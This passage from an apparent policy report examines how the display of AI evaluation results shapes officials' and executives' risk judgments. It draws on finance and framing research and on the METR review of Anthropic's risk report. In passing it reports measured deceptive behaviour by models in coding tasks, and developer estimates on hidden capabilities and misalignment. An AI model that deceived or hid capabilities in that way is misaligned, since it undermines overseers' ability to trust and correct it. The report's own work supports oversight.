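| Sensitivity analysis | The loss from a hypothetical change in rates or prices | A 10% fall in the euro would cost $11 million |
| Value at risk | The loss that market movements could cause over a chosen period, with a chosen probability | There is a 5% chance of losing more than $4.5 million in a month |

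The company could report a much smaller or larger value at risk, without changing its deposits, by choosing a different time period and probability. It has a 5% chance of losing more than about $1 million in a day, and a 1% chance of losing more than about $22 million in a year. The SEC limited this freedom a little by requiring companies to assume a price change of at least 10% in a sensitivity analysis and use a confidence level of at least 95% for value at risk, unless they can justify something else.

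An analyst can work out the other two figures from the table by adding assumptions about the exchange rate. Working backwards from value at risk is harder, because the analyst must guess how volatile the company assumed the euro to be. Value at risk also leaves out how bad the worst months could get. If readers of the table and readers of value at risk judge the risk differently, the cause could therefore be the format, the missing information or both.

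Companies may also choose a different format for each type of portfolio or category of market risk, according to a guide by the accounting firm EY (2010). One annual report can therefore contain a table for interest rate risk and a value-at-risk figure for currency risk, which investors cannot simply add together.

Hodder, Koonce and McAnally (2001) used psychological research to predict how investors would respond to Item 305. They warned that the choice of format could affect how risky the same exposure seemed. In later experiments, Koonce, Lipe and McAnally (2005) found that investors' judgments of financial instruments depended on the instruments' labels as well as on the exposure.

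The rule seems to have helped investors despite these problems. After companies began to comply, trading in their shares reacted less to changes in interest rates, exchange rates and, on weaker evidence, commodity prices. This suggests that investors disagreed less about how exposed each company was to those changes.

AI developers could borrow sensitivity analysis by reporting how often a model completes an attack with the testers' budget and again with ten times that budget. Officials would then learn something about the errors that confidence intervals leave out, such as those caused by weak elicitation.

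### Dollars, percentages and suspicion

The choice of units can change how risky a company looks. Nelson and Rupar (2015), in *Numerical Formats within Risk Disclosures and the Moderating Effect of Investors' Concerns*, found in two experiments that investors judged risk to be higher when they saw dollar amounts rather than equivalent percentages. In the invented example, a possible loss of $11 million would seem worse than the same loss stated as 10% of the deposits. One explanation is that people respond to the size of a number as well as the proportion it represents, so 10 chances in 100 can feel greater than 1 in 10.

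Suspicion of the company weakened the effect only when investors both knew that managers could choose the format and had enough mental capacity to think about what that choice implied.

AI developers have a similar choice between rates and counts. Suppose a safeguard fails on 0.2% of harmful requests, and the developer expects a million such requests a year. It can report either the failure rate or the 2,000 expected failures. If officials respond as the investors did, the count will alarm them more. Reminding them that the developer chose the display may do little good if they are skimming a long system card before a meeting.

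The dollar and percentage versions were equivalent, so the experiments are strong evidence about the effect of the display itself. They are weaker evidence about how officials would respond to AI evaluation results, because the participants were not professional investors and financial losses have a unit that most people already understand. An official may not know whether 2,000 safeguard failures is a lot.

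### Distorted graphs in annual reports and at the GPT-5 launch

Companies can also print accurate numbers but graph them inaccurately. Beattie and Jones (1992) examined graphs in the annual reports of 240 large British companies. They measured distortion as (a/b − 1) × 100, where a is the percentage change shown by the graph and b is the percentage change in the data. If profits rise from 100 to 110, the true increase is 10%. On an axis that starts at 50, the second bar is 20% taller than the first, so the distortion is 100%.

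About 30% of the graphs of key financial figures were distorted by more than 5%, and on average the graphs exaggerated the trend by about 11%. Companies were also more likely to graph these figures when performance was good. Even accurate graphs could therefore give readers too favourable a picture, since a company with falling profits might have printed no graph.

In a later experiment, Beattie and Jones (2002) tested how much distortion it takes to change readers' perceptions. They concluded that companies should keep it below 10% to avoid misleading readers. The average exaggeration in their earlier survey was just large enough to be misleading by that standard.

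OpenAI made much larger errors at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. In a chart of coding test scores, the bar for the older model o3, which scored 69.1%, was the same height as the bar for GPT-4o, which scored 30.8%. GPT-5 scored 74.9%. If the other bars were to scale, GPT-5's bar was 143% taller than o3's, although its score was only 8.4% higher. That is a distortion of about 1,600% on Beattie and Jones's measure.

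Another chart showed how often the models behaved deceptively in coding tasks. The printed rates were 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, yet GPT-5's bar was much shorter. OpenAI's written announcement gave GPT-5's rate as 16.5%, so here the printed number was wrong and the bar was more accurate.

The errors look accidental, because one made GPT-5 look better and the other showed a much worse safety result than the model had achieved. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the episode a "mega chart screwup". Viewers noticed the errors quickly because the bars plainly did not match the numbers. Readers are less likely to notice when an axis starts at 50.

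### A shorter prospectus

Regulators often respond to confusing disclosures by asking for shorter ones. In 2009 the SEC began letting mutual funds give investors a summary prospectus of a few pages instead of the full legal document. Beshears, Choi, Laibson and Madrian tested the change with 186 Harvard employees, who chose funds for a portfolio and were paid based on how those funds performed.

The summary saved people time but hardly changed their choices. Participants who read it did not choose funds with lower charges, even when the investment would last only a month, which made an upfront charge especially costly. After a 5% upfront charge, a fund must gain about 5.3% within the month for the investor to break even.

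A shorter system card might likewise save an official an hour without improving the decision. That would still be useful, especially if the official would otherwise not read the card. But the investors in this experiment apparently failed to use a figure that was easy to find, so making a figure easier to find may not be enough. In the experiment on impact assessment cards described earlier, however, the choice of document did affect the quality of people's work. Having to write a recommendation may have made those participants use more of what they read than the fund investors, who chose from a menu.

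The length of a document can itself persuade readers. In an experiment on company reports, investors saw two firms with the same arrangements for overseeing risk, and they thought the board and managers were better at managing risk when those arrangements were described in more detail. A system card of more than 200 pages may reassure readers in the same way, although a developer that runs many tests will also have more to report.

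### Accurate numbers and slanted words

Vague language gives an author more room to persuade than a number does. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang asked 145 academic social scientists to describe the measured effects of real policy programmes. Each could use a precise number, such as an increase of 3 percentage points, or a phrase such as "moderate effect". The researchers rewarded the scientists either for informing policymakers accurately or for persuading them that the effect was large. They then showed the descriptions to 66 policymakers, who estimated the true effects.

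Experts chose words instead of numbers 12.5% of the time when they were trying to be accurate, and 41% of the time when they were trying to persuade. They seldom gave false numbers, but they were comfortable choosing words that suggested a larger effect. The effects they communicated were 49% larger when they used words, which is like describing a true increase of 3 points as about 4.5. The policymakers then believed that the effects were larger.

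This experiment is unusually relevant because real policymakers read messages from experts. But the experts wanted an effect to look large, while an AI developer defending a release would usually want a risk to look small. The incentive to slant was also part of the experiment, so we can't tell from the results how often experts slant their descriptions at work. Thaler and colleagues recommend giving numbers and words together, which would make a slanted description easier to spot.

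Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies heavily on words to describe risk. In its argument about misaligned models, the company calls hidden capabilities "unlikely", severe, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", and the expected harm from known problems "low". These words leave readers unable to tell whether the company has been cautious or optimistic, though they are not evidence that it tried to mislead.

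Mixing numbers and words can also cause problems. Accounting rules require companies to quantify the risk of a hedge, but not the risk it offsets. *When Do Qualitative Risk Disclosures Backfire?* (He, Tan and colleagues, 2019) examined how investors respond when companies describe the hedged risk only in words. System cards can similarly give a precise score for a dangerous capability but only a general description of the safeguards, so readers can't calculate how much of the danger remains.

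### Anthropic's speed-up of almost two

A dispute over Anthropic's August report shows how a true statement can leave out what readers most need to know. The company wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The financial press repeated the claim in similar terms, as in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

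METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

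METR was right about the wording. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would be equally true of a speed-up of 1.2 and one of 1.97. At 1.2, a company makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 14 months, and at 1.97, as much as it used to make in nearly 24. Readers also couldn't tell from the public phrase that the company considered a value above 2 plausible. This wording could easily cause an omission effect, which the company could have prevented by printing the estimate with its range.

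METR and Anthropic disagreed less about the facts than about the wording. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR's later estimate is harder to compare with August because it measured a different quantity. Anthropic had described how much AI sped up its research, while METR estimated how much faster the models were improving for any reason and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier rate. Anthropic's statement that AI's effect was below a factor of 2 could therefore be correct even if overall progress had doubled.

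The evidence gathered at Anthropic could support several very different headlines.

| What the figure describes | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| An analysis that included other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment of progress on well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
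| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own speed with AI | About 12 times |

The last figure came from informal polls on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) points out that the link between benchmark progress and wider real-world capability is also uncertain. An official who saw only the figure of 12 would form a very different view from one who saw only the figure of 1.4.

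METR had also criticised the previous risk report, from February. That report used a staff survey as evidence that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It considered the survey weak evidence in any case, because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

METR agreed with the February report's conclusion, but partly because of its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. Readers without other evidence could therefore have reached the right conclusion only by trusting Anthropic. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version after the review, which suggests that outside reviewers can improve how a developer presents its results.

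### Anthropic's reasons for withholding the evidence

Anthropic's right to redact non-public information gave it some control over METR's report too. METR could disclose when a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but not always the redacted information itself. This included intermediate measures of progress and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

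Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In a letter to a British parliamentary committee on 4 December, White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, said that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers (White, 2026). She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify and described them as a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

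This reason is plausible, and it weakens the inference that hidden evidence must reflect badly on the company. Details of how to train models faster would be valuable to a competitor whatever they implied about safety. METR's published conclusion was also more alarming than Anthropic's August wording, so the company did not use its redaction rights to suppress an unwelcome conclusion. Mowshowitz still thinks METR was implying that the evidence it could not publish was stronger than the evidence it published.

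Readers have to rely on METR's judgment instead. METR took no payment from Anthropic but acknowledged, according to Bot Mutiny, that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

Byrne (2026), who chairs the parliamentary committee, replied the same day. He recognised the case against publication but said it did not rule out giving the report to the committee in confidence, and he asked for an unredacted copy by 11 December. His distinction is a good one, because commercial secrecy justifies keeping the details from competitors, and officials who can keep a secret pose much less commercial risk. Each extra reader still makes a leak somewhat more likely, though, and the company would suffer much of the harm.

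### What the law requires about the form of reports

AI rules currently specify more about what developers must report than about how they must display it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable.

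The code lets developers express a risk estimate as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another suitable format, in numbers or in words. It gives them more choice than Item 305 does and has no equivalent of the SEC's minimum price change or confidence level. The European fund indicator discussed earlier, by contrast, uses the same bands for every fund. However, the code calls for random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from the evaluations, so officials can check part of the evidence themselves, though the public may get only a summary.

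California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must include the results and say how much outside evaluators were involved, and they can do this in a system card. The law does not require a score, an interval or a comparison with earlier models.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A badly distorted chart could conceivably break this rule even if its numbers were right, but it is unclear from the wording how much distortion would count. Developers may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish under the law, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

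New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It does not set a standard display for evaluation results, so two developers could comply and still publish reports that nobody could compare.

Item 305 shows that a regulator can allow several formats while limiting the choices within each. A modest version for AI would let developers choose between charts and tables but require them to report the number of tasks, the number of attempts and the test conditions. A rule that fixed the format would make reports easier to compare, but it could quickly become outdated as developers replace old tests.

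### Where the analogy with investors fails

Investors can eventually check many claims companies make about market risk. If a bank says it has a 5% chance of losing more than a certain amount on any trading day, it should lose more than that on about 12 or 13 days in a year of 250 trading days. If it does so on 40 days, its risk model is probably wrong. Officials cannot check a claim about an AI catastrophe in this way, so a misleading display may go uncorrected for much longer.

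Share prices also combine the judgments of many people. A few well-informed traders can profit when others misread a report, and their trades push the price towards a better estimate. AI risk has no such price, so nobody profits from correcting a minister who misreads a system card.

Professional readers may also need less help than the people in many of these experiments. The American Accounting Association describes research in which hyperlinks between written descriptions of risks and the financial statements appeared to help ordinary investors. A separate test with 92 professionals found no significant difference. Evaluators at a government institute may resemble the professionals, while a minister with ten minutes to read a briefing may be more like the ordinary investors.

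The incentives also differ. A company reporting market risk nearly always wants the risk to look small, but an AI developer may want a model to look powerful to customers and harmless to regulators. The same cyber score can attract customers and warn regulators. Officials therefore cannot assume that every distortion makes a model look safer than it is. The misdrawn coding chart at the GPT-5 launch, for example, exaggerated the model's ability.

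An official often has powers that a small investor lacks, such as the power to request the raw results or summon executives to answer questions. But an investor who distrusts a report can sell the shares, while an official remains responsible for people the model could harm.

The analogy with financial disclosure fits company leaders least well, because their own company chooses the public display. They can ask to see any test result but rarely have time to read them all. Their staff choose what goes on the first page of an internal briefing, and a team that has worked for months towards a release has reasons to make the risk look small.

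## How officials and company leaders read results, and what helps them

Officials, like company leaders, have little time to read results. In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk for people who test AI models, Wei warns that a policymaker may have only about a minute to read a one-page summary. For *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 10 experts on AI evaluation and concluded that auditors use evaluation reports more than policymakers do. Two of the experts said that policymakers often read the reports without going into detail.

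Most experiments on display formats tested patients, students or other members of the public. Officials have more practice with evidence, which might protect them from a misleading display, but that practice may not help much when they have only a minute to read.

### How officials valued more effective programmes

The best direct comparison between officials and the public comes from *Understanding and increasing policymakers' sensitivity to program impact* (Toma and Bell, 2024). According to the 2022 draft, 191 employees of 22 US federal agencies took part. All of them worked with evidence about government programmes, and their most common pay grade was the second highest of 15.

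Each official read about six invented programmes and chose the highest cost at which they would fund each one, using a list of amounts from less than $1,000 to $1 billion. Toma and Bell randomly varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it changed the final outcome or only a step towards it. For programmes that changed only a step, the description gave the share of people who went on to the final outcome.

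Multiplying these figures gives a programme's impact in person-years. Suppose an advertisement for a health group reaches 1 million people and raises the share who click on it by 10 percentage points. If one in 100 of the extra people who click joins the group as a result, and the effect lasts a year, the impact is 1,000 person-years (1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 1).

Toma and Bell measured officials' sensitivity to impact as an elasticity. If one programme has k times the impact of another, an official with elasticity e values it k^e times as highly. For example, if it has ten times the impact, an official with an elasticity of 1 values it ten times as highly, while an official with an elasticity of 0 values the two programmes equally.

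The officials' elasticity was 0.33, so they valued a programme with ten times the impact only about twice as much, and one with 1,000 times the impact about ten times as much. Toma and Bell describe this as a 33% rise in value when impact doubles, but the formula gives 26% (2^0.33 = 1.26).

Officials may be somewhat more sensitive to a programme's impact than the public, but both groups fell far short of valuing programmes in proportion to their impact, which would be an elasticity of 1. *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*, from the Office of Evaluation Sciences, the government office that ran the experiment, gives a 90% interval of 0.21 to 0.45 for the officials' elasticity. A representative sample of 500 Americans had an elasticity of 0.21, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.147).

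Officials responded most to how long the effects lasted (elasticity 0.58), and less to the number of people reached (0.24) and the type of outcome (0.23). Days and years are familiar units, whereas the type of outcome required a calculation. An AI evaluation result is probably more like the type of outcome, since a reader must work out what a test score means for real attacks.

Officials differed widely in their sensitivity to impact. The most sensitive quarter valued programmes roughly in proportion to their impact, while the least sensitive quarter hardly distinguished between programmes whose impacts differed by a factor of 1,000. Some of this spread must be noise, because Toma and Bell had only six valuations from each person. Officials who read about programmes in their own policy area were more sensitive, but grade and self-reported experience with evidence made no significant difference.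 A senior official who is new to AI may therefore be little better than a junior one at reading a system card.

A low elasticity is not necessarily a mistake. An official might see value in launching any new programme, or doubt that a programme for millions of people would work as promised, although the instructions told participants to assume that it would. However, when Toma and Bell surveyed another 250 members of the public, the typical respondent thought that value should rise tenfold when impact does. Respondents also expected other people's valuations to rise about ninefold.

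### A side-by-side table and an impact calculator

Toma and Bell tested two decision aids on the same officials. One aid, a side-by-side table, showed two versions of the same programme on a single screen. The first version had high values for reach, outcome and duration, and the second had a low value for one of the three.

The impact calculator showed the annual cost per person helped next to each total cost on the list. For the health group with an impact of 1,000 person-years, a total cost of $3 million would appear with $3,000 per person per year. Officials could have calculated these figures themselves from the description.

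| Who judged, and with what aid | Elasticity | Value of 10 times the impact | Value of 1,000 times the impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials, no aid | 0.33 | 2.1 times | 10 times |
| Officials, side-by-side table | 0.59 | 3.9 times | 60 times |
| Officials, calculator | 0.53 | 3.4 times | 38 times |
| Public, no aid | 0.21 | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| Public, side-by-side table | 0.46 | 2.9 times | 25 times |
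| Public, calculator | 0.38 | 2.4 times | 14 times |
| Public, both aids | 0.60 | 4.0 times | 65 times |

The side-by-side table raised the officials' elasticity by 0.26, and the calculator raised it by 0.20. The gains for the public were 0.25 and 0.17. The aids helped both groups about equally, which is good evidence that a display can make officials more sensitive if it does so for the public. Only the public saw both aids together, and their combined gain of 0.39 was close to the sum of the separate gains.

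The calculator added no new facts, so the gain it produced among real officials is a format effect. This shows that at least part of their low sensitivity came from the difficulty of the sums. The side-by-side table gave officials another programme to compare with, so its gain may partly reflect the extra information, as the evaluability hypothesis predicts.

Both aids worked mainly by lowering the value that officials put on the weakest programmes. With the side-by-side table, officials easily saw which of two versions was better, but they had more trouble telling apart versions with a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the best version's impact.

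The aids helped only while officials were using them. Officials who had used one were no more sensitive when they later valued a programme without it. Toma and Bell therefore recommend building aids into reports instead of using them for training. The Office of Evaluation Sciences adds that officials could consider several proposals on the same day.

Only 13% of the 1,469 officials whom the researchers invited to the experiment took part, and they were probably more interested in evidence than those who declined. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* notes that their answers were first impressions, whereas officials usually consider real decisions for longer. Real decisions also involve colleagues and political pressure, which could make officials either more or less sensitive to impact.

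### What the aids could look like for AI results

If officials' judgments of danger were as insensitive to scale as these valuations, a model that would cause ten times as much harm as another would seem only about twice as dangerous to them. This is an inference, because the valuations concerned spending rather than risk. Officials are used to pricing programmes, but few have a familiar unit for the danger of an AI model, so they may be even less sensitive to differences in danger.

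A side-by-side table for AI would show a new model next to an older one whose risks officials know, with both tested on the same tasks under the same conditions. Developers could add this to a system card with almost no extra work. The officials had trouble distinguishing between the weaker programmes, which suggests that the table should also show the size of the gap between the two models, because readers may notice only which one is stronger.

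An equivalent of the calculator for AI evaluations would convert test scores into a measure closer to harm. For the two invented models discussed earlier, whose safeguards sometimes fail, a report could give "19 completed harmful tasks per 1,000 harmful requests" for the old model and 12 for the new one. Readers would no longer have to combine the safeguard failure rate with a capability score themselves.

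A calculator for AI evaluation results would need more assumptions than the one for programmes, which only multiplied facts from the descriptions. For an attack with several steps, the result depends heavily on whether the model's failures are independent or clustered, as in the earlier ten-step example. The calculator should show results for both cases, because showing only one would make officials more sensitive to a figure that might be wrong.

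Toma and Bell also warn that an aid draws attention to whatever it includes. Their aids may have led officials to give more weight to how long effects lasted even for programmes where this mattered less, although the pattern could be due to chance (p = 0.109). An AI calculator that counted successful attacks but ignored their severity could likewise lead officials to treat a defaced website and a hospital shutdown as equally serious.

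### Success and failure framing

A developer can report the same result as a success rate (the model refused 98% of harmful requests) or as a failure rate (it complied with 2% of them).

An online experiment with 1,406 Italian local politicians tested this kind of framing using an invented report about school meals. Some politicians read that 90% of the meals met national standards, some read that 10% did not, and some read both figures. The figures appeared either in a sentence or in a pie chart.

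They also varied the argument for spending more on the meals. Some politicians read that the plan would save money, others that parents were increasingly worried, and others that children would eat healthier and more ethical food. A fourth group read no such argument. Combining the three framings, four argument conditions and two formats gave 24 versions, and each politician saw one at random.

The politicians then chose a change in school lunch fees, from a 5% cut to a 10% rise that would pay for better meals.

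| Figures shown | Average fee change |
|---|---|
| 90% of meals met the standards | +3.6% |
| 90% met them and 10% did not | +3.8% |
| 10% of meals did not meet them | +4.5% |

The gap between the success and failure versions was about 0.9 percentage points, or 0.28 standard deviations. The researchers call this a strong effect, and it was the largest of the three they studied. The argument about health and ethics raised the preferred fee by 0.6 points, while the other two arguments had no clear effect. A chart lowered the preferred fee by about 0.4 points compared with a sentence, mainly because more politicians chose to leave fees unchanged.

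Framing and format change only how information is presented, setting aside differences in how easily people read a chart. Rhetoric changes more than the presentation, because an argument about children's health gives politicians another reason to spend money.

The version with both figures led to nearly the same answers as the success version. Printing both figures, the obvious remedy for a framing effect, thus largely removed the extra concern that the failure figure caused by itself. It is unclear whether this improved the politicians' decisions, because there is no correct fee to compare them with.

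Charts may also weaken other kinds of influence. The argument about health and ethics raised the preferred fee by 1.1 points when the figures were in a sentence and by almost nothing when they were in a chart. The framing effect was also smaller with a chart (0.8 points instead of 1.1), but that difference could be chance. The results for combinations are tentative because the researchers made 35 estimates, and one or two would probably look significant even if nothing had any effect.

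Framing, rhetoric and format together explained only about 3% of the variation in the politicians' answers. Their views about school meals, taxes and public spending presumably mattered far more. A change of wording may have just as little effect on an official with strong views about AI. But even a small average effect could matter in a close vote or release decision.

### The advice to frame risks negatively

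A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend that AI companies use negative framing when they present a safety case to executives and regulators, because positive framing may encourage them to take risks. For example, they prefer saying that a risk will happen 10% of the time to saying that it won't happen 90% of the time.

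Their evidence comes from medicine, where patients are more likely to accept a drug if they hear that 90% of people have no side effects. The Italian experiment supports the advice a little more directly, since its participants were politicians and the failure figure led them to favour more action. Neither result shows that negative framing leads to better decisions. If an official overestimates a model's danger, a more alarming description makes the error worse.

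Framing also differs from Toma and Bell's aids because it can make officials more worried without helping them tell models apart. For example, an official might rate two models 4 and 6 out of 10 for danger after reading success rates, but 5 and 7 after reading failure rates. Both ratings rise, but the gap between them is still 2 points.

The case for reporting failure rates is stronger when a safeguard nearly always works, because a small gain near 100% can halve the failures. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs an average of 25 to get past a safeguard that refuses 96% of harmful requests, 50 at 98% and 100 at 99%. The failure rate shows these differences more clearly than the refusal rate, so reporting it may make officials more sensitive to real differences as well as more worried.

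Negative framing can also show how doubts add up in a long argument. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ = 0.95). With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion would be about 70%. An executive might be satisfied with "95% confidence in every component" but not with the same argument described as having "a 30% chance that at least one component is wrong".

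The 30% figure depends on the assumption that the components are independent. Barrett and colleagues point out that confidence could be higher if several different arguments supported the same claim.

For a dangerous-capability evaluation, it is less obvious which framing is negative, because a model's failure to complete an attack is good news for the public. "Completed 62 of 100 attacks" is therefore the negative framing, and "failed 38 of 100 attacks" is the positive one. A rule to report failures would have the wrong effect here, so the advice about negative framing makes sense only if "negative" means harmful to people.

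Executives also have to weigh a model's benefits. If a report describes risks as failures and benefits as successes, both may look larger than they otherwise would, and it is hard to predict which will be exaggerated more. A better default is to state the harmful outcome first and give the other figure beside it, as in "complied with 20 of 1,000 harmful requests and refused 980". This shows readers both outcomes, though the Italian result suggests it may cause less alarm than the failure figure alone.

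Barrett and colleagues also suggest a chart for executives that shows the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence. They call for randomized trials with the intended readers. They add that a display's designers should stay out of the feedback rounds, which is sensible because designers easily see in a chart what they meant it to show.

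### How results reach the people who decide on release

At the largest AI companies, the people who decide on a release usually receive a report or recommendation written by others. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, staff summarise a model's test results in a Capabilities Report and its protections in a Safeguards Report. The advisory group mentioned earlier, a committee of senior employees, reviews both reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. OpenAI has since revised the framework, so some of these details may have changed.

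Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since replaced, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer received a report on whether a model had reached a capability threshold and decided whether to go ahead. If they chose to go ahead, they had to share the report and their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that selects some of the directors.

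Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, staff prepare a safety case when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. A governance body within the company must find the case adequate before the model becomes generally available.

These documents show how results reach decision makers, but not how the display affects their judgment, because none compares leaders' responses to the same result in different forms. They do suggest where the display could matter most. A committee that reads a full capabilities report sees scores and intervals, while a chief executive may respond mainly to the committee's recommendation. A recommendation that says only "adequate" omits the same details as a risk band.

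Companies could reduce this loss of information by putting the main scores, the thresholds and any dissenting views on the same page as the recommendation. According to VoxDev's profile of the economist Mattie Toma, research evidence is significantly more likely to spread through an organisation when researchers share it with senior rather than junior staff. That work did not test AI results, but it suggests that a clear first page for leaders could also inform their staff.

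### A plain-language card for evaluation results

Officials outside the companies have to piece together results from system cards, rankings and research papers. Evaluation Cards, an online tool launched in June 2026, collects these results in one place and marks what is missing. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (*Evaluation Cards*, 2026) designed the tool after reviewing 52 papers and interviewing 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists (10 according to the abstract).

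All the policy specialists wanted clear takeaways, because policymakers have little time to piece together technical details. The tool therefore opens in a summary mode, which explains in plain language what a test measures, who it is for and what its main caveat is. A missing test setting appears as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented". Readers who want technical details can switch to a research mode based on the same records.

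Reuel and colleagues applied the tool to public results for 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring method. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one piece of information needed to repeat the test. The most common omissions were the maximum answer length and the temperature, a setting that controls how much the model's answers vary.

Developers documented their own tests especially poorly. For 180 pairs of models and benchmarks with published results from both the developer and an outside group, the developers reported none of the basic settings, and the outside groups reported about 17% of them on average. Staufer and colleagues found similar gaps in 20 evaluation reports on leading models. Only 7 of the reports specified the evaluators' access, computing power or time.

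These omissions can change what an official concludes about a model. One organisation reported that Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, while another reported 61.8%. Reuel and colleagues found differences above their 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure.

Some of these disagreements are probably noise, because the same threshold applies to tests of every size. If two organisations tested the same model on separate samples of 100 tasks, and its true success rate was 50%, their scores would differ by more than 5 points in over 40% of cases. Officials who see the warning could conclude that one organisation had made a mistake when both had tested the model properly.

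The warning about missing settings does little to help an official decide which results to trust if it appears on 96.5% of them. It may still put pressure on developers to publish their settings, and it would become more informative if many of them did. For a minister, though, not knowing the temperature setting usually matters less than not knowing whether the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, so a summary that gave both omissions equal prominence would waste some of the reader's time.

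Nobody has tested how the cards affect judgments of risk. The people interviewed were generally positive, and one called the time saved "huge", but liking a display is weak evidence that it works. In the risk matrix experiments described earlier, more people preferred the labels that led to worse answers. Reuel and colleagues plan further usability tests. Researchers could also run a randomized trial in which officials receive either a card or the original reports, then answer which of two results comes from an independent tester and whether the two scores are comparable.

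### What a small sample of officials can detect

Officials and company leaders are difficult to study in experiments partly because there are so few of them. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the effect is real. With n people in each of two groups and the usual 5% significance test, the smallest effect they can detect with that power is about (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n) standard deviations. With 100 people per group, this is about 0.4 standard deviations.

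On a yes-or-no question, such as whether to delay a release, that corresponds to a difference of about 20 percentage points. If 50% of officials would choose a delay after seeing one display, about 70% would have to choose it after seeing the other.

Many of the effects researchers have found are smaller than this. The table shows the chance that a trial with 100 people per group would detect effects of the same size as some found in earlier studies.

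| Earlier effect | Size in standard deviations | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reductions more persuasive than absolute ones | 0.66 | Over 99% |
| Relative reductions seem larger than absolute ones | 0.41 | 83% |
| Failure figure instead of success figure, Italian politicians | 0.28 | 51% |
| Chart instead of sentence, Italian politicians | 0.11 | 12% |

A non-significant result would therefore be weak evidence that display makes no difference. If the two groups of 100 differed by 0.1 standard deviations, the 95% interval would run from about −0.18 to 0.38, which includes both no effect and an effect larger than that of failure framing on the Italian politicians.

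Significant results from small trials tend to overstate the true effect. If the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, a trial with 100 people per group will detect it only 29% of the time. The estimates that reach significance will average about 0.37, nearly twice the true effect, because only unusually large ones pass the test. A journal or company that publishes only significant findings would therefore greatly exaggerate how much display matters.

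A trial needs about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. At Toma and Bell's response rate of 13%, researchers would have to invite about 6,000 officials to fill two groups, and there may not be that many who work on the most capable AI models. There are even fewer company leaders. With 15 in each group, a trial could reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation or more.

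Researchers can learn much more from the same people by asking each of them for several judgments, as Toma and Bell did. Suppose 200 officials each judge one model in one display and a similar model in another, with the order and pairing randomised. If their two answers have a correlation of 0.5, the smallest detectable effect is 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.4 if each official judged only one model. The two displays show different models because officials who recognised a result might repeat their earlier answer to be consistent.

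*What policymakers want* (2026) uses a related method, in which policymakers choose between pairs of programmes. The experiment randomly varies several features of the evidence at once, such as whether an evaluation had 100 or 1,000 participants and whether the description mentions cost. A version for AI evaluations could vary the score, the human baseline, the interval and the risk band in the same way to estimate how much each one changes an official's choice. This would mostly measure omission effects, since adding or removing a baseline changes what the official knows.

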